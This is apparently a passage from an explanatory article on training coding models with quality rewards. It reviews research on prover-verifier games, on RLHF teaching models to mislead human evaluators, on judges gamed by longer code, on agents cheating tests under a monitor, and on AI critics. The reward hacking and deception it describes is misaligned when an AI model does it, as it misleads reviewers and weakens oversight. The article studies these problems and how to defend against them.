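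The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The team wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75. With that number, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of the completion times are therefore their own estimates. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company that employs the lead author.

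For the question of faults, the bigger problem with Borg and colleagues' experiment is that it compared code written with and without AI assistants, rather than clear and unclear code. If the assistants left the structure much as it was, the result can't show the effect of better structure. The second group also had to extend a working program, which is a different task from noticing that a program is wrong. The study was run in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

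### Training maths solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI came closer to measuring whether training can make mistakes easier to see, though they worked on grade-school maths. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, calls a solution legible if people accept it when it is right and aren't fooled by a similar-looking wrong one. This standard is stricter than neatness, because neat work can still present mistakes as persuasively as correct steps.

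OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on maths problems with outcome supervision, aiming only for right answers. The model got better at maths, but its solutions became harder to check. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

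The team's remedy was a game between two models. A small *verifier*, with about a thousandth of the large model's training compute, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model, the *prover*, tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The team adds the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that the verifier is less likely to be fooled in the same way again.

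Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. The helpful prover's reward is

- *v*, if *v* is positive and the answer is right;
- −*v*, if *v* is positive and the answer is wrong;
- −1, if *v* is zero or negative.

A correct solution that scores 3 above average therefore gains 3, and a wrong one with the same score loses 3. An unconvincing solution loses only 1. The helpful prover thus loses the most for a mistake that looks very convincing, the kind of fault a reviewer is most likely to miss.

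In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on, and by the end they could check them as well as they could check the original model's. But the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained purely for right answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. This is much closer to rewarding code for a reviewer's approval. Contractors did not become significantly better at judging these solutions. The evidence is weak because the pilot had only ten people, and they saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. Still, it fits the idea that much of the improvement under the other reward came from penalizing convincing mistakes.

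A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), suggests that solutions can be made more legible without becoming less accurate. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The original solutions were right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten ones on 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten text was shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found it easier to check.

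The same division of labour would suit code. One model could write a working program, and another could restructure it while tests confirm that its behaviour hasn't changed. The second model would preserve the first one's bugs, just as Kim and Lee's rewriting model kept the solver's wrong answers. Restructuring a faulty program helps reviewers only if it makes the fault easier to see.

All this work used problems with known answers, and Kirchner's contractors had less than a minute per solution. Code reviewers have more time but much more to read, and nobody can look up the right answer to a pull request.

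### More approval without more correct programs

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic prediction is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well on it. The researchers asked people to judge work the model produced before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

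In the programming test, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write tests for it. In the other test, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and they were also shown an argument for that answer. Full test suites determined whether the programs were correct, and readers without a time limit determined the correct answers to the questions.

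| Task | Rise in approval, points | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

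Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct work barely changed. The students would have approved about 30 of every 100 wrong programs from the model before training and 48 after it. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

One detail supports the optimistic prediction about structure. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students found the logic harder to follow, so they relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. A reward for clear structure would have discouraged these changes and might have made some of the faults visible. The experiment can't confirm this, because training changed both what the programs did and how readable they were.

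The programming result also partly reflects weak tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests predicted the students' verdicts nearly as well as one student's verdict predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The question-answering experiments did use models of human judgement, and they showed the same pattern. All of the trained models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact error rates may not carry over to today's coding agents.

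The natural remedy is to reward code for quality only if it passes tests, but this does little good if the tests are superficial. The reward that caused the trouble also required programs to pass tests, but only two. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the full test suite, which had 34 tests on average, more programs were correct, and the incorrect ones misled people far less often.

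Tests can also check the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* describes a model that explores a repository and judges whether the tests for a training task match its written instructions. Some mismatched tests had nothing to do with the task, and others required a typo in the output. When the model was given examples and the project's real fix, it found 87% of the tasks that humans judged well matched, and about 76% of the tasks it passed were well matched by the same standard. Training only on tasks that passed this filter improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third. The filter makes the test gate more reliable, but somebody still has to write tests for the faults that matter.

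### Judging a web page by looking or by using it

The Qwen team had a similar problem with code for web pages. A page can load without an error and still have a menu that doesn't open, so the team first used a language model to judge pages from their source code and screenshots. Each task had a checklist averaging about 26 items, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

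In tests on 671 tasks, this static judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. On individual pairs of pages, however, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, depending on how ties are treated. Ranking models is easier because errors on single pages can average out. But reinforcement learning compares a few attempts at one task, so a quirk of the judge can determine which attempt is rewarded.

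*The Verification Horizon* reports that the static judges favoured longer code, and that models trained against them wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript (the languages that control a page's appearance and behaviour) to raise their scores. The team then built a system that tests the page by using it. One model reads the page's structure and plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judge scores the recording against the checklist. With this reward, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks than with either static judge.

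The team also used the interactive judge in a simpler form of training. A model made four attempts at each task, the judge picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This result doesn't show that a static judge would have picked worse examples, so the evidence for running the page comes mainly from the reinforcement learning comparison. The judge also still sees the source code, so code could still be written in a way that earns a higher score than it deserves.

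Running the code is a good way to find faults that appear when the program runs. An interactive judge for `save_report` could try to save to a full disk and notice that no error appears. For a comment like the one about `LOG_WARNING()`, though, the judge still has to read the code, and the length problem arose from judging code by reading it.

### Why design comments are especially exposed

Suppose a model has learned that reviewers like type hints and documentation, and it writes this version of the function that swallows an exception:

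```python
def save_report(report: Report, path: Path) -> None:
    """Save the report to disk, handling errors gracefully."""
    try:
        write_file(path, report.render())
    except OSError:
        pass
```

The code still loses the report when the disk is full, but it now looks more professional, and the description makes the fault sound like a deliberate choice. If the fault produced a wrong total instead, a test could fail and counter the good impression. For most design comments, no test result can counter that impression, so the reward depends entirely on the reviewer or judge noticing the fault anyway.

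Training also learns cheap fixes sooner than expensive ones. A model can add a description by writing one line, whereas moving code to the right module requires it to read other files and understand why the modules are separate. Say a model adds a description in half of its attempts but reuses the project's existing storage code in only 2%. With four attempts per task, as in the GRPO example, the attempts differ on the first criterion in

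1 − 2 × 0.5⁴ = 87.5%

of groups, and on the second in only about 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. Only groups that differ give a signal, so tripling the weight of the architectural criterion makes its signal stronger but no more frequent.

This imbalance may fade. Once the model almost always writes descriptions, that criterion no longer separates its attempts, and the model can gain most of the remaining reward only by improving on the harder criterion, good architecture. Whether training reaches that point depends on how long it runs and whether the judge can recognise good architecture. In Kadam's results, static-analysis issues fell by a third but human ratings hardly moved, which suggests that the model had learned only the easy fixes.

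MONA would not help much against flattering descriptions, because it targets reward hacks that span multiple steps and a flattering description fits within one pull request. Extra reviewers would not help much either, because most reviewers may like the same surface features.

Developers can reduce this risk by scoring architectural comments separately, so that good documentation can't make up for bad structure. FrontierCode's blockers already work this way for evaluation. Developers could also remove documentation and type hints before a judge scores the code's structure, for the same reason that a fair test of Robeyns and Aitchison's model would remove them. Both precautions are sensible, but neither has the experimental support that full test suites and interactive judges have.

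### Updating the judge as the model improves

A judge that works at the start of training may fail later, because the model keeps producing new code and training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. Reward hardening, in which people try to fool the judge before training begins, finds only the weaknesses those people think of. The alternative is to keep training or correcting the judge with examples of what fooled it.

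Kirchner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this can work. After each round, they trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier and counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. The number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps, while those with a thousandth could still be fooled until round four.

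Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could too easily predict its mistakes. The researchers say that poor settings might explain both failures. If settings don't explain the second failure, developers who use a copy of the coding model as its own judge may run into the same problem.

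For coding agents, the evidence comes from the Qwen team's behaviour monitor, whose list of forbidden shortcuts grew during training. In the run with no monitor, the share of passes achieved without cheating fell sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high, so a developer who watched only the tests would have missed the decline. However, *The Verification Horizon* compares an updated monitor only with no monitor, so it is unclear whether updating the list works better than keeping it fixed.

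Both projects could check whether the judge had overrated an output, because maths answers can be verified and logs record whether an agent fetched someone else's fix. Only a maintainer can tell whether a patch that looks good to a design judge is badly structured, and maintainers often disagree. Updating a design judge would therefore require a steady supply of careful human reviews, preferably of the patches it scores highest, because overrated patches are most likely to be among those.

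A more robust verifier doesn't automatically help people, either. In Kirchner's pilot, which rewarded only convincingness, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors didn't get better at spotting mistakes.

### AI critics that help reviewers

Developers can give the reviewer help instead of making code easier to check. An AI critic points out possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. The best-known example for code is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024). Its successors today are automated reviewers such as CodeRabbit, which comment on ordinary pull requests.

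Review comments may help a second reader find faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 students and professionals looked for bugs in Java code, and some of them could see existing review comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 11 people, a tool that showed which other code a change might affect helped them find more bugs and find them faster.

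Rewarding good design could make code look so tidy that people stop reading it closely. An AI critic that focuses on what the code does could draw their attention back to the lines that matter. CodeRabbit's comments, for example, mostly concern function, unlike those of human reviewers.

It is unclear whether critics can find the faults that training hides. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance for evaluators hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, and their own results give reason to worry. They tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, scoring 99.3% where guessing would score 50%. But it did hardly better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading programs had arisen from ordinary training.

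A critic tested only on planted bugs could look equally impressive and fail in the same way. A better test would use faulty programs that were written by a model trained for approval and that human reviewers had already approved, and measure how many more of them reviewers catch with the critic's help. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their sneaky prover could supply subtly flawed work for training critics. Developers would also have to keep the critic used in review separate from the one that supplies the reward, because a coding model trained to satisfy a critic will learn to write code that the critic doesn't flag, including faulty code, which would make that critic the least likely to detect the faults in review.
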